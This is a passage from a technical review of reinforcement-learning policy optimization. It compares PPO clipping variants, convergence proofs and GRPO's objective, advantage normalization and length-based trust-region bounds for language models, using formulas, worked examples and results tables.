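*Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (Sun, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) similarly limits what each sample can gain, by capping the product (r − 1) · A at 0.01. A sample with A = 2 reaches the cap at a ratio of 1.005, and one with A = 0.1 reaches it at 1.1. This addresses a weakness of PPO, which allows the same change in ratio whatever the size of the advantage. The method beat PPO on five of six robot tasks and kept the ratios much better bounded. But its theorem has the same flaw as ESPO's. The penalty is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest absolute value of the product, and the gain is at most 1/(1 − γ) times that value, so the theorem cannot guarantee that any update is an improvement if γ is 0.5 or more.

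### A quadratic penalty

Simple Policy Optimization (SPO) subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of r − 1:

r · A − |A| / (2ε) · (r − 1)²

For A = +1 and ε = 0.2, the term is 1.0 at r = 1, peaks at 1.1 when r = 1.2, then falls to 1.0 at r = 1.4 and −0.5 at r = 2. Unlike PPO's objective, this one gives every sample a gradient on both sides of the peak.

Xie and colleagues prove that each sample's term is highest at exactly 1 + ε for a positive advantage and 1 − ε for a negative one. The theorem covers one sample at a time, so it doesn't ensure that all samples in a shared network can reach their peaks together. A short calculation gives a limit for the whole batch, however. If an update doesn't lower the objective, the total penalty can't exceed the total gain:

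Σ |A| · (r − 1)² / (2ε) ≤ Σ A · (r − 1) ≤ Σ |A| · |r − 1|

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the root-mean-square of r − 1, with each sample weighted by |A|, is then at most 2ε. This bound holds even if the maximization is not exact. The clipped objective gives no such bound. At the robot's fork, every tunnel probability from 0.28 to 1 maximized it.

The limit applies only to the sampled actions and only weakly constrains those with small advantages. It also does not guarantee a higher return. The penalty resembles a trust region, but the user sets its strength through ε, which need not be related to the constant in the TRPO theorem.

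Xie and colleagues tested both methods on six robot tasks with policy networks of three and seven layers, without changing any other settings. For each task, they recorded the highest batch average of |r − 1| during training.

| Network | PPO, highest average of \|r − 1\| | SPO, highest average of \|r − 1\| | Tasks on which SPO scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers | 0.16 to 0.23 on four tasks, above 2,500 on two | below 0.19 on all tasks | 3 of 6 |
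| Seven layers | 113 to 4,019 | below 0.2 on all tasks | 6 of 6 |

The true average of |r − 1| over the old policy's actions is twice the TV, so it can never exceed 2. A batch average can still reach 4,000 because the network trained on the same samples used to compute the average. Training greatly raised the probability density of particular actions in the batch, and a few very large ratios dominate the mean. ESPO's stopping rule uses the same kind of estimate, but it stops long before the estimate becomes this distorted.

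With the deeper network, PPO's scores collapsed on most tasks, while SPO's improved on almost all. With three layers, PPO scored higher than SPO on half the tasks, including three of the four where PPO's average ratios had stayed moderate. SPO's quadratic penalty therefore seems most useful where ordinary clipping fails to keep the ratios moderate, and it can lower scores somewhat elsewhere.

### A pull that weakens for extreme ratios

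The quadratic penalty has no upper limit, so one sample with an extreme ratio can dominate the gradient of a whole batch. *ANO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods by their gain, the slope of a sample's term divided by A. A gain of 1 gives the same gradient as the plain surrogate, a gain of zero gives no gradient, and a negative gain pulls the ratio back.

Their method, Anchored Neighborhood Optimization (ANO), starts from the gain it wants and works backwards to the objective. For a good action, the gain is

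κ₊ · ν · (1 − E) / ( (1 + E)(E + ν) ), with E = exp( a · (r − 1 − ε) )

The user chooses ε, the upper limit κ₊ and the strongest pull κ₋, and simple formulas then give a and ν. The gain is 1 at r = 1 and zero at r = 1 + ε. Beyond that point it falls to κ₋ and then climbs back towards zero. Bad actions get a mirrored version of the curve. For a good action and ε = 0.2, the gains of the four objectives are:

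| r | Clipping | Rollback (α = 0.3) | SPO | ANO (κ₊ = 10, κ₋ = −1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 0 | −0.3 | −1 | −0.76 |
| 2.0 | 0 | −0.3 | −4 | −1.49 |
| 5.0 | 0 | −0.3 | −19 | −0.03 |

The drawback of this design, shown in the last row, is that a good action whose ratio has already reached 5 gets almost no correction, much as under ordinary clipping. ANO therefore has to correct ratios before they get that far. Zhang and colleagues borrow the design from robust statistics, where some methods deliberately ignore extreme outliers, and they argue that such samples are too unreliable to act on. But for a bad action whose ratio has risen, the gain approaches 10, so ANO pushes the ratio back down much harder than PPO does.

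The theory behind ANO offers no usable guarantee. Its main theorem is about an objective with hard limits on how far each ratio can move from 1. It states that for some non-negative limits, the exact maximizer can't lower the return. Limits of zero already make this true, because they forbid any change to the policy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing the hard limits would be intractable and would make updates prohibitively small, so they treat ε as a setting to tune.

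In practice, ANO keeps ratios closer to 1 than PPO does. Across 40 Atari games with ε = 0.1, 7.9% of PPO's samples were out of range on average, compared with 1.2% for both SPO and ANO. In a small experiment with one run per method, a language model trained to summarize forum posts drifted less from its starting point under ANO than under PPO (a KL divergence of 39.5 against 54.0). A separate model rated ANO's summaries 7.6 out of 10, SPO's 7.4 and PPO's 6.8.

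The three methods scored nearly the same on six robot tasks at the usual learning rate of 0.0003. Zhang and colleagues then raised the rate to 0.001 and changed nothing else. The scores are averages over the middle half of the runs, and a score of 1 matches an expert policy.

| Method | Usual learning rate | Higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| ANO | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| SPO | 0.925 | 0.864 |
| PPO | 0.919 | 0.418 |

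At the usual learning rate, the confidence intervals overlap almost completely, and ANO's first place depends on using its best clip width. With ε = 0.2 it scored 0.876, below PPO. Clipping was enough while the steps were short, but at the higher rate, where they were about three times as long, PPO lost more than half its score, while the two objectives that pull ratios back lost little.

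## Which proofs that PPO improves or converges exist, and what do they assume?

*Mirror Learning* (Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster, 2022) proves that PPO never lowers the return and eventually finds the best policy. The proof assumes that PPO sets the action probabilities separately in every state and maximizes the clipped objective exactly. In practice, PPO takes a limited number of gradient steps on a network whose weights affect all states at once. Because these versions differ, the proof does not contradict Lascu and colleagues, who write that the clipped objective does not generally guarantee improvement.

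### Improving every state separately

Write C(s) for the clipped objective in a single state:

C(s) = Σ π_old(a|s) · min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Suppose the advantages are exact, and the policy in one state can change without affecting any other. Then exact maximization can't lower the return:

1. If the policy in state s stays the same, every ratio is 1 and C(s) is the old policy's average advantage, which is zero.
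2. The full objective is a weighted average of C(s) over the states that the old policy visits. Since the states are independent, maximizing the average maximizes C(s) in each of them, so C(s) ends up at zero or higher everywhere.
3. The minimum never exceeds r · A, so the new policy's average advantage in the state, Ā(s), is at least C(s). It is therefore never negative.
4. By the performance difference identity, the change in return is an average of Ā(s) over the states that the new policy visits, multiplied by a positive constant. It can't be negative either.

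The new policy must again take only actions that the old policy can take, so it reaches only states that the old policy can reach.

If the delivery robot can set its behaviour at the fork and in the tunnel independently, exact maximization with ε = 0.2 raises the probability of entering the tunnel from 0.1 to at least 0.28 and the probability of driving slowly from 0.5 to at least 0.6. The return rises from 1.08 to at least 1.32.

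This argument requires neither clipping nor a limit on the step size. Without clipping, C(s) equals Ā(s), and maximizing it puts all the probability on the action with the largest advantage. This is policy iteration, a classic method for small problems. The robot would always enter the tunnel and drive slowly, earning 3.6, the highest possible return. The surrogate may still be wrong about how much the return will rise, but if no state has a negative average advantage, a change in how often the policy visits each state can't turn the gain into a loss.

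The second step fails when states share weights, because a change can raise the objective in one state and lower it in another, as happened in the two-state problem. It can also fail without shared weights if optimization stops before the maximum, because the average may have risen while C(s) is still negative in some state.

### Clipping as a drift penalty

Mirror learning extends this argument to a whole family of algorithms. Each update maximizes the average advantage minus a penalty, the drift, over a set of allowed policies called the neighbourhood. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the neighbourhood as a hard constraint on how far the policy can move. A valid drift must meet two conditions in every state:

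- It is never negative, and it is zero if the policy stays the same.
- Its gradient is zero at the old policy.

To fit PPO into this family, Kuba and colleagues rewrite the clipped term as

r · A − max( 0, (r − clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)) · A )

The drift is the part after the minus sign, averaged over the old policy's actions. With ε = 0.2, a sample with A = +1 and r = 1.5 contributes 0.3 to the drift. The same sample contributes nothing at r = 0.7, where PPO doesn't clip it. The drift is zero inside the clipping range, so its gradient at the old policy is also zero.

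According to the theorem, each PPO update raises the return by at least the average drift in the starting states, and the return converges to the best possible value. When the robot raises its tunnel probability to 0.28, the drift at the fork is 0.1 × (2.8 − 1.2) × 0.72 ≈ 0.12. If the robot also drives slowly with probability 0.6, the true gain in return is 0.24.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an update made some state worse, so that its average advantage minus its drift was negative. Restoring the old behaviour in that state alone would give a policy that scores higher, so the update had not found the maximum. A neural network generally can't restore its old behaviour in one state and keep all its other changes, so this better policy may not be available.

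The convergence part has another gap because it relies on the drift having zero gradient, which PPO's drift lacks for an action that already has probability zero. Suppose the robot's old policy drives slowly in the tunnel only a tenth of the time. Entering the tunnel is then worth 0.36, while the street is worth 1. Exact maximization at the fork reduces the tunnel's probability to zero, because the street's ratio can rise only to 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, which is below the cap of 1.2. The return rises from 0.94 to 1. But no later batch will include the tunnel, and the clipped objective never rewards raising its probability again, although always entering and driving slowly would earn 3.6. The theorem excludes this case by requiring data from every state, which PPO's own sampling does not ensure. A softmax network never reaches a probability of exactly zero, but it can get so close that the robot almost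 never tries the tunnel.

A drift of zero also meets both of the theorem's conditions, so the plain surrogate gets the same guarantee as PPO, although it did far worse than clipping in the 2017 experiments. This casts doubt on Kuba and colleagues' claim that the theorem helps explain why PPO performs so well. In the same experiments, the adaptive KL penalty did slightly better than any fixed penalty, even though the theorem covers fixed penalties. Kuba and colleagues nevertheless say that the adaptive penalty failed in practice, and they blame the sudden changes in its coefficient, which make the drift discontinuous.

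Their tests used three toy problems, the largest a five-by-five grid, with one run per method. Returns rose as predicted, but they did not test the clipping drift.

*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) considers PPO as implemented, with gradient steps instead of exact maximization. If PPO takes N steps with learning rate η and shortens any gradient longer than c to length c, the weights can move by at most N · η · c. The paper treats the ball of this radius around the old weights as an implicit neighbourhood. With 320 steps, a learning rate of 0.0003 and c = 0.5, the radius is 0.048. This limit holds for plain gradient steps but not for Adam, which rescales the gradients. Even where it holds, it doesn't ensure that the steps find the best policy in the ball, or that the ball contains the restored policy required for the proof.

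### Hard limits on every ratio

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning*, replace clipping with a real constraint. They maximize the surrogate subject to

1 − ε ≤ r(s, a) ≤ 1 + ε, for every state and action

The surrogate is linear in the ratios, so the solution puts them at their limits, 1 + ε for better actions and 1 − ε for worse ones. The probabilities must still sum to 1, so actions holding half the old probability must become more likely and the rest less likely. The solution therefore separates better actions from worse ones at the *median* action value in the state, whereas PPO uses the mean.

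An exact half-and-half split isn't always possible. At the robot's fork, the tunnel has probability 0.1 and the street 0.9. With ε = 0.2, the tunnel goes up to its limit of 0.12, but the street falls only to 0.88, a ratio of about 0.98. To cover such cases, Ao and colleagues add a small smoothing penalty of strength λ, which gives the general solution

r(s, a) = 1 + ε · tanh( (Q(s, a) − μ(s)) / 2λ )

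Here Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the ratios stay within their limits. μ(s) is a smoothed median that makes the new probabilities sum to 1. As λ shrinks, the solution approaches that of the original problem.

Their improvement theorem gives the exact gain:

J(π_new) − J(π_old) = ε/(1 − γ) × the average of tanh( (Q − μ) / 2λ ) · (Q − μ), over states from d_new and actions from π_old

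The two factors always have the same sign, so the gain can't be negative. The state-by-state argument explains this too, since every state has an average advantage of zero or more. Under the solution with very small λ, the robot enters the tunnel with probability 0.12 and drives slowly with probability 0.6, which raises the return from 1.08 to 1.14.

A network may be unable to represent this solution. The practical algorithm, Bounded Policy Optimization (BPO), therefore trains the network towards it by minimizing the average of

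|r − r*| · |A|

where r* is the target ratio from the formula. Unlike the clipped objective, this loss pulls a ratio back once it passes its target. When λ is small and the mean and median agree on which actions are good, this is the same as the rollback from the Truly PPO paper with α = 1.

The exact theorem doesn't carry over to BPO. In the two-state problem, minimizing BPO's loss gives the same harmful update as maximizing the clipped objective. Ao and colleagues prove a bound for networks, but it subtracts several penalties for differences between the network's policy and the target policy. One of these penalties alone exceeds the largest possible gain unless the network's probabilities differ from the target's by a total of less than (1 − γ)/γ in every state, which is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. With ε = 0.2, the target differs from the old policy by at most 0.2 on this measure, so the bound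 can guarantee improvement only if the network reproduces that change almost exactly in every state.

BPO also has to estimate what the theorem takes as known. It learns the mean value with one network and the median with another, and it averages the loss over the old policy's states. In ten runs per task, the final scores were:

| Task | PPO | BPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,230 | 4,871 |
| Humanoid | 781 | 1,570 |
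| Hopper | 2,498 | 3,505 |
| Swimmer | 362 | 355 |
| Breakout | 360 | 375 |
| Pong | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| Boxing | 95.7 | 94.7 |
| Asterix | 9,472 | 11,248 |

BPO's Humanoid scores varied greatly between runs, but its ratios were more stable than PPO's on the standard tasks. In tests on four simulated robots walking over rough ground, it did much better than PPO on one humanoid and slightly better on two other robots. In a separate test on that humanoid, replacing the median with the mean made little difference, so most of the benefit probably comes from pulling ratios back. Adding another loss term that the bound requires did not help.

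### Convergence to the best policy

The remaining proofs mostly concern where PPO ends up after many updates. Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, start by treating PPO as a classification problem. Apart from a constant, maximizing a sample's clipped term is the same as minimizing

|A| · max( 0, ε − sign(A) · (r − 1) )

This is the hinge loss, a standard way to train classifiers. The sign of the advantage is the correct label, and r − 1 is the classifier's output. The loss reaches zero once r − 1 has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least ε. Networks tend to get the sign wrong mainly when the advantage is close to zero, and the weight |A| means those mistakes add little to the loss. Huang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain PPO's robustness.

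Their first theorem assumes that the policy is stored as a table, the advantages are exact, and training keeps sampling every action in every state. Under these assumptions, the value of each state converges to the best possible value. The update uses entropic mirror descent, which multiplies the sampled action's probability by a positive factor and then rescales all the probabilities in that state to sum to 1, so no action's probability ever reaches zero.

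In this setting, every update also improves the policy. Each batch contains at most one action per state. If that action's probability goes from p to p′ and the others keep their proportions, the new policy's average advantage in the state is

A · (p′ − p) / (1 − p)

For example, raising the probability of an action with A = +1 from 0.2 to 0.24 gives 0.05. The result is positive whenever the probability rises when the advantage is positive or falls when it is negative, with or without clipping.

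The second theorem covers neural networks, but it applies to a variant of PPO with two steps per round. The variant first uses mirror descent to compute target probabilities for the states in the batch, then trains the network by regression to match them on actions drawn uniformly at random. Ordinary PPO instead takes gradient steps directly on the network's weights. After T rounds, the average value of the *best* policy so far, taken over the states that the optimal policy visits, is within an amount proportional to 1/√T of the optimal policy's average value.

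The clip width determines how many of the mirror descent steps take effect but not their size, so it changes only the constant in front of 1/√T. The theorem therefore gives no reason to choose ε = 0.2 over another value. It also assumes a finite set of actions and very wide two-layer networks whose weights stay near their starting values. An earlier version, *Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2021), presented the result as the first proof that clipped PPO converges to the global optimum.

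### Convergence to a stationary point

Other proofs model PPO's gradient steps more closely but reach weaker conclusions. They show that the gradient of the true return becomes small, so the policy approaches a stationary point. That point may be the best policy, a worse local maximum, a saddle point or a plateau. *On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip* (Jin, Li and Wang, 2024) proves such a result and gives its convergence rate. According to Su and colleagues, the result holds up to an error from biased advantage estimates, and the proof does not model how the value network learns.

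Döring and colleagues ask whether reusing a batch is worth the growing error in the surrogate's gradient. With exact gradients, n batches, K steps per batch and a small enough learning rate η, they prove that

the smallest squared gradient ≤ 2Δ/(ηnK) + c · η² · (K − 1)(2K − 1)

where Δ is how far the initial return is from the best possible, and c depends on the problem. More steps per batch shrink the first term, but the second grows roughly with K² because the old data becomes less reliable. If the learning rate is very small, the first term dominates and reuse helps. The version with shuffled minibatches adds errors from finite batches and inaccurate advantages, which don't vanish however long training continues.

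That proof simplifies clipping by dropping every sample whose ratio is outside the clipping range, even if the ratio moved against the advantage. This amounts to PPO without the minimum in its objective, which failed in experiments by Wang, He and colleagues. The theorem doesn't contradict that failure, because it requires small steps and has constants that Döring and colleagues call huge.

In October 2026, Su and colleagues added a value network that learns alongside the policy. Errors in the predicted values distort the policy's gradient, and each policy change alters the values the network should predict. To limit this feedback, the proof requires a coupling number ρ to be below 1. This number grows with the square of the policy's learning rate relative to the value network's. The proof multiplies all the errors by 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ = 0.5 doubles them. If the advantages use complete observed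 returns instead of predicted later values, ρ is zero.

Clipping appears in this bound only as a source of error, because it removes part of the gradient. The proof *assumes* that the mean KL divergence from the old policy never exceeds a budget κ. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of |r − 1| is then at most √(2κ), so at most a fraction √(2κ)/ε of the samples can be outside the clipping range. For κ = 0.001, this limit is 22% at ε = 0.2 and 45% at ε = 0.1. The error term is proportional to κ · (1 + 1/ε)², which more than triples when ε falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

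A smaller KL budget reduces both this term and the error from reusing old data, so the stability that people usually credit to clipping comes from the budget. Su and colleagues caution that a larger upper bound doesn't prove that a narrower clip causes more error in practice. PPO would also need another mechanism, such as early stopping, to stay within the budget. Checking the KL divergence on one batch doesn't prove that the true mean is small enough.

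If the learning rate and KL budget shrink and the batch size grows at suitable rates, the bound on the average squared gradient falls in proportion to T^(−2/5), where T is the total number of gradient steps, so making the bound four times smaller takes 32 times as many steps. The proof also assumes that every action has at least some minimum probability and that the value network can represent the true values. Su and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover unrestricted neural PPO.

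### Why convergence does not imply improvement at every update

The table shows which quantities each proof treats as known and how its algorithm differs from PPO in practice.

| Result | Exact or assumed | Estimated | PPO as run? | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuba and colleagues | Advantages, maximization, separate policy in each state | Nothing | No | Improvement at every update, and convergence to the best policy |
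| Ao and colleagues, exact solution | Advantages, maximization, separate policy in each state | Nothing | No | Improvement at every update |
| Ao and colleagues, BPO | The bound uses true advantages and the worst mismatch in any state | The program estimates advantages, medians and targets | No, different loss | Improvement if the network matches the target closely enough |
| Huang and colleagues, table | Advantages, separate policy in each state | Nothing, but batches cover only some actions | No, mirror descent | Improvement at every update, and convergence to the best policy |
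| Huang and colleagues, networks | Networks can represent the values | Values and target policy | No, two-step update | The best policy so far approaches the optimum |
| Jin and colleagues | No model of value network training | Advantages | Close | Convergence to a stationary point, up to an error |
| Döring and colleagues | Limit on errors in the advantages | Advantages and gradients | Close, but with symmetric clipping | Convergence to a stationary point, up to an error |
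| Su and colleagues | KL budget, minimum action probabilities | Advantages, values and gradients | Close, but without normalized advantages | Convergence to a stationary point, if the errors shrink |

A training run can converge even though many of its updates lower the return. Suppose the best possible return is 10, and successive policies earn 8, 9, 7, 9.5, 8.5 and 9.8. The gap between the optimum and the best policy so far shrinks from 2 to 0.2, although two of the five updates lowered the return. A bound on the best policy so far would still hold if the next policy earned much less than 9.8. An engineer would have to save the earlier policies and work out which was best to benefit from such a bound.

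A small average gradient doesn't show whether a single update raised or lowered the return, or whether the policy is good. A robot that enters the tunnel once in a million trips has a gradient close to zero, because small changes to its weights hardly affect how often it goes in, but it earns only about 1 point per trip instead of 3.6.

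## How does GRPO carry the clipped ratio to language models, and what becomes of the bound?

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping formula, but the argument that the updates improve the policy is weaker for language models than for robots. A response can run to thousands of tokens, each of them an action, and GRPO replaces the learned advantages with one score for the whole response.

### Text generation as a decision process

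The policy is now the language model, the state is the text so far, and each action adds one token. The current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets out. The response ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

The reward usually comes once, at the end of the response. For a mathematics problem, a program gives 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is usually 1, so a correct response gets the same reward however long it is. J is then the model's average success rate on the training prompts.

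Apart from the prompt, the policy determines every state it visits, and only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so small changes in token probabilities compound. If a new policy makes each token of a 1,000-token passage 0.1% less likely, it produces that passage only 37% as often as the old policy did. The surrogate does not account for this because it weights states by how often the old policy visits them.

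Before GRPO, the usual algorithm for this kind of training was PPO, especially for learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and PPO trains the language model to write responses that score well. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO, describes two drawbacks of PPO's value network. The network is typically about as large as the language model, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to make accurate at every token, because the reward model usually scores only the finished response.

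### The GRPO objective

GRPO does without a value network by comparing several responses to the same prompt. The old policy writes a group of G responses, and a reward model or a checking program gives each one a reward Rᵢ. GRPO then maximizes the average, over prompts and over the responses in each group, of

1/|oᵢ| × Σₜ [ min( rᵢₜ · Aᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β · Kᵢₜ ]

The sum runs over the tokens of response i, and |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in it. The token ratio rᵢₜ is the new policy's probability of token t, given the prompt and the earlier tokens, divided by the old policy's. GRPO clips each token's ratio separately, as PPO does for each action. The last term, Kᵢₜ, estimates the KL divergence from a third model, the reference model, and β sets its weight.

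The advantage compares the response with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. GRPO assigns each response's advantage to all its tokens. If a wrong response has 300 tokens of sound reasoning before an error in the last line, those 300 tokens get −0.58 too. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with a reward for each reasoning step, in which a token's advantage depends only on the current and later steps.

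If all eight responses are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this would happen to 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 problems with recorded success rates.

### The reference model does not supply a trust region

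GRPO compares the new policy with two others. The old policy changes with every batch, and clipping refers to it. The reference model stays the same for much longer. In the procedure from *DeepSeekMath*, the current policy becomes the new reference only at the start of each outer round, which covers many batches. The penalty for one token is

Kᵢₜ = π_ref/π_new − ln( π_ref/π_new ) − 1

where both probabilities are for that token. It is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. For example, it is 0.19 if the new policy makes the token twice as likely as the reference model does.

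A limit on the distance from the reference model isn't a limit on the size of one update. Take a state with three possible next tokens:

| Model | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Old policy | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| New policy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The old and new policies both have a KL divergence of 0.146 from the reference model, so on average the penalty is the same for both. But the TV between them is 0.4, a very large change for one update. The penalty can even favour a large step, since moving from the old policy back to the reference would have a TV of 0.2 and would reduce the penalty to zero.

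A very strong penalty would limit updates indirectly, because if every policy in a run stays within a TV of 0.1 of the reference, no two of them can be more than 0.2 apart. But a penalty that strong would also keep the model from learning much, and engineers add the penalty for a different reason. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy near them. A rule-based checker doesn't have this problem, so they set β to zero, which also means they don't have to run the reference model.

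Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO*, also treat the two separately. Their objective includes a KL penalty towards the reference model. Among methods that limit the change from the old policy, they list TRPO and Truly PPO as enforcing a trust region, and PPO and GRPO as not enforcing one.

### One advantage for a whole response

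The TRPO proof relies on the old policy's advantages averaging to zero in every state, but GRPO's advantages average to zero over a group of responses instead. If a model solves a problem 25% of the time overall, but 80% of the time after a good opening, the tokens that follow this opening have an average advantage of about 0.8 − 0.25 = +0.55, ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation. GRPO therefore tends to reward whichever token comes next, including one that lowers the chance of success from 80% to 70%.

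Subtracting the group mean from the reward does no harm to the average gradient at the start of an update. Liu and colleagues show that subtracting any number that doesn't depend on the chosen token leaves the average gradient unchanged, because token probabilities sum to 1. The group mean does depend slightly on the token, since it includes the response's own reward. But Bay and Yearick show that this only multiplies the advantages by (G − 1)/G, or 0.875 for a group of eight, compared with using the mean of the other responses. The reward minus the group mean is therefore a noisy but fair substitute for the token's true advantage.

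Once the ratios differ from 1, the substitution matters more. As with PPO, adding a constant to all advantages in a state can change which policy scores higher on the clipped objective. The clipped objective is still a lower bound on the unclipped objective for the same batch, because it takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, whatever the advantages are.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

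Bay and Yearick treat each response as a single action and prove an exact formula for a prompt's contribution to the first gradient step when rewards are 0 or 1. The contribution is the standard deviation σ of the rewards times the difference between the average gradient of the log-probability for correct responses and the average for wrong ones. If GRPO did not divide the advantages by σ, the factor would be σ².

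| Correct responses out of 8 | Factor with division, σ | Factor without division, σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Evenly split groups have the most influence with or without the division, but the division reduces the difference. With the division, a group with one correct response has 66% as much influence as an evenly split group, compared with 44% without it.

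This changes what GRPO maximizes. If p is the success rate on a prompt, then in large groups GRPO raises the average of 2 · arcsin(√p) instead of the average of p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.05, so a small gain on the hard prompt raises this average 2.3 times as much as an equal gain on the medium one.

Suppose an update raises the success rate on one prompt from 5% to 7% and lowers it on another from 50% to 47%. The average success rate falls by half a percentage point, but the arcsine average rises by 0.012. Smaller changes in the same proportion would also lower the average success rate and raise the arcsine average. So even a proof that GRPO always improves its own objective wouldn't show that the average success rate goes up.

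Small groups weaken the effect. Based on Bay and Yearick's figures for groups of eight, the hard prompt's gains count only about 1.3 times as much, and the update in the example would no longer raise the objective. At that size, two thirds of the hard prompt's groups contain no correct response, so they contribute nothing. With groups of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used, the factor is much closer to the full 2.3.

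### Dividing by length

Liu and colleagues identified another bias, caused by the factor 1/|oᵢ|. The gradient of the expected reward is a plain sum over tokens, without this factor. In the group of eight, each token of a wrong response has a weight of −0.58/200 = −0.0029 if the response is 200 tokens long, but only −0.00029 if it is 2,000 tokens long. GRPO therefore penalises each token of a long wrong response much less than each token of a short one. Among correct responses, it favours the short ones, because their tokens get more positive weight.

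Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. It uses the reward minus the group mean as the advantage, and it divides the sum over tokens by the same constant for every response.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on competition mathematics. Under both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems. Some of the growth in length that people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning may therefore come from the objective. Liu and colleagues also found the same division by length in five open-source PPO programs.

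Before the first step of an update, Dr. GRPO's average gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the true success rate. The original GRPO lacks this property, so even an arbitrarily small step can lower J. PPO's surrogate is at least correct for small steps when its advantages are exact.

### A bound for responses of finite length

With γ = 1, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² in the TRPO theorem is infinite. Responses have a maximum length, however, and Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use it to derive a finite bound. They start from an exact identity, with averages over responses from the old policy:

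J(π_new) − J(π_old) = the average of R · Σₜ (rₜ − 1) − Δ

Δ = the average of R · Σₜ (rₜ − 1) · (1 − the product of all token ratios after t)

The first term is the surrogate's gain and Δ is its error. To derive the identity, Qi and colleagues replace the old policy with the new one, one token position at a time. At token t, the old policy has generated all the earlier tokens and the new policy generates all the later ones. The surrogate uses the old policy for the later tokens too, and Δ accounts for the difference.

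Let T be the maximum number of tokens, R_max the largest absolute reward, and TV_max the largest TV between the policies in any state. The bound on Δ takes three steps:

1. The average of |rₜ − 1| is twice the TV between the policies at token t, so it is at most 2 · TV_max.
2. The product of the later ratios differs from 1, on average, by twice the TV between the two policies' distributions over the rest of the response. Each remaining token adds at most TV_max to that distance, so the average difference is at most 2(T − t) · TV_max.
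3. Multiplying the two and adding up over all tokens gives a total of at most 2T(T − 1) · R_max · TV_max².

The result is

J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ the surrogate's gain − 2T(T − 1) · R_max · TV_max²

The length T has the same role in this bound as 1/(1 − γ) has in the TRPO theorem. The surrogate uses the plain reward, so the bound doesn't cover either of the divisions that Dr. GRPO removes.

### How the penalty grows with length

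The penalty grows with the square of the length. In the table, rewards are between 0 and 1, and TV_max is 0.001, so no update moves more than a thousandth of the probability in any state.

| Maximum length T | Penalty at TV_max = 0.001 | Clip width must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.0010 |
| 4,096 | 34 | 0.00024 |
| 16,384 | 537 | 0.00006 |

At 4,096 tokens, the penalty is 34 times the largest possible reward. The longest responses in the table are as long as the limit used in several of Qi and colleagues' experiments.

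The last column repeats the best-case calculation for PPO. If every ratio is at the edge of the clipping range, TV is ε/2 in every state, and the surrogate can gain at most T · ε/2. This gain exceeds the penalty only if ε is below 1/(T − 1). For 4,096 tokens, the usual clip width of 0.2 is about 800 times that limit.

Qi and colleagues prove a second bound, whose penalty is 4 · R_max times the TV summed over a response's tokens, averaged over responses. This penalty grows only linearly with response length, and they consider the bound better suited to long responses. At an average TV of 0.001 per token, the penalty for 4,096 tokens is about 16 · R_max. The bound can limit how much an update might lose, but it can't guarantee an improvement, because the surrogate's gain is at most 2 · R_max times the same averaged sum, or half the penalty.

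Tighter bounds exist, and *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares several for responses of 4,096 tokens, with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at any token and rewards between 0 and 1.

| How the bound limits the change in earlier text | Growth with length | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up the largest TV per token | T² | 1,677 |
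| Adds up the KL divergence, then applies Pinsker's inequality | T^1.5 | 35 |
| Uses the KL divergence of the whole response, set to 0.01 | T | 8.2 |
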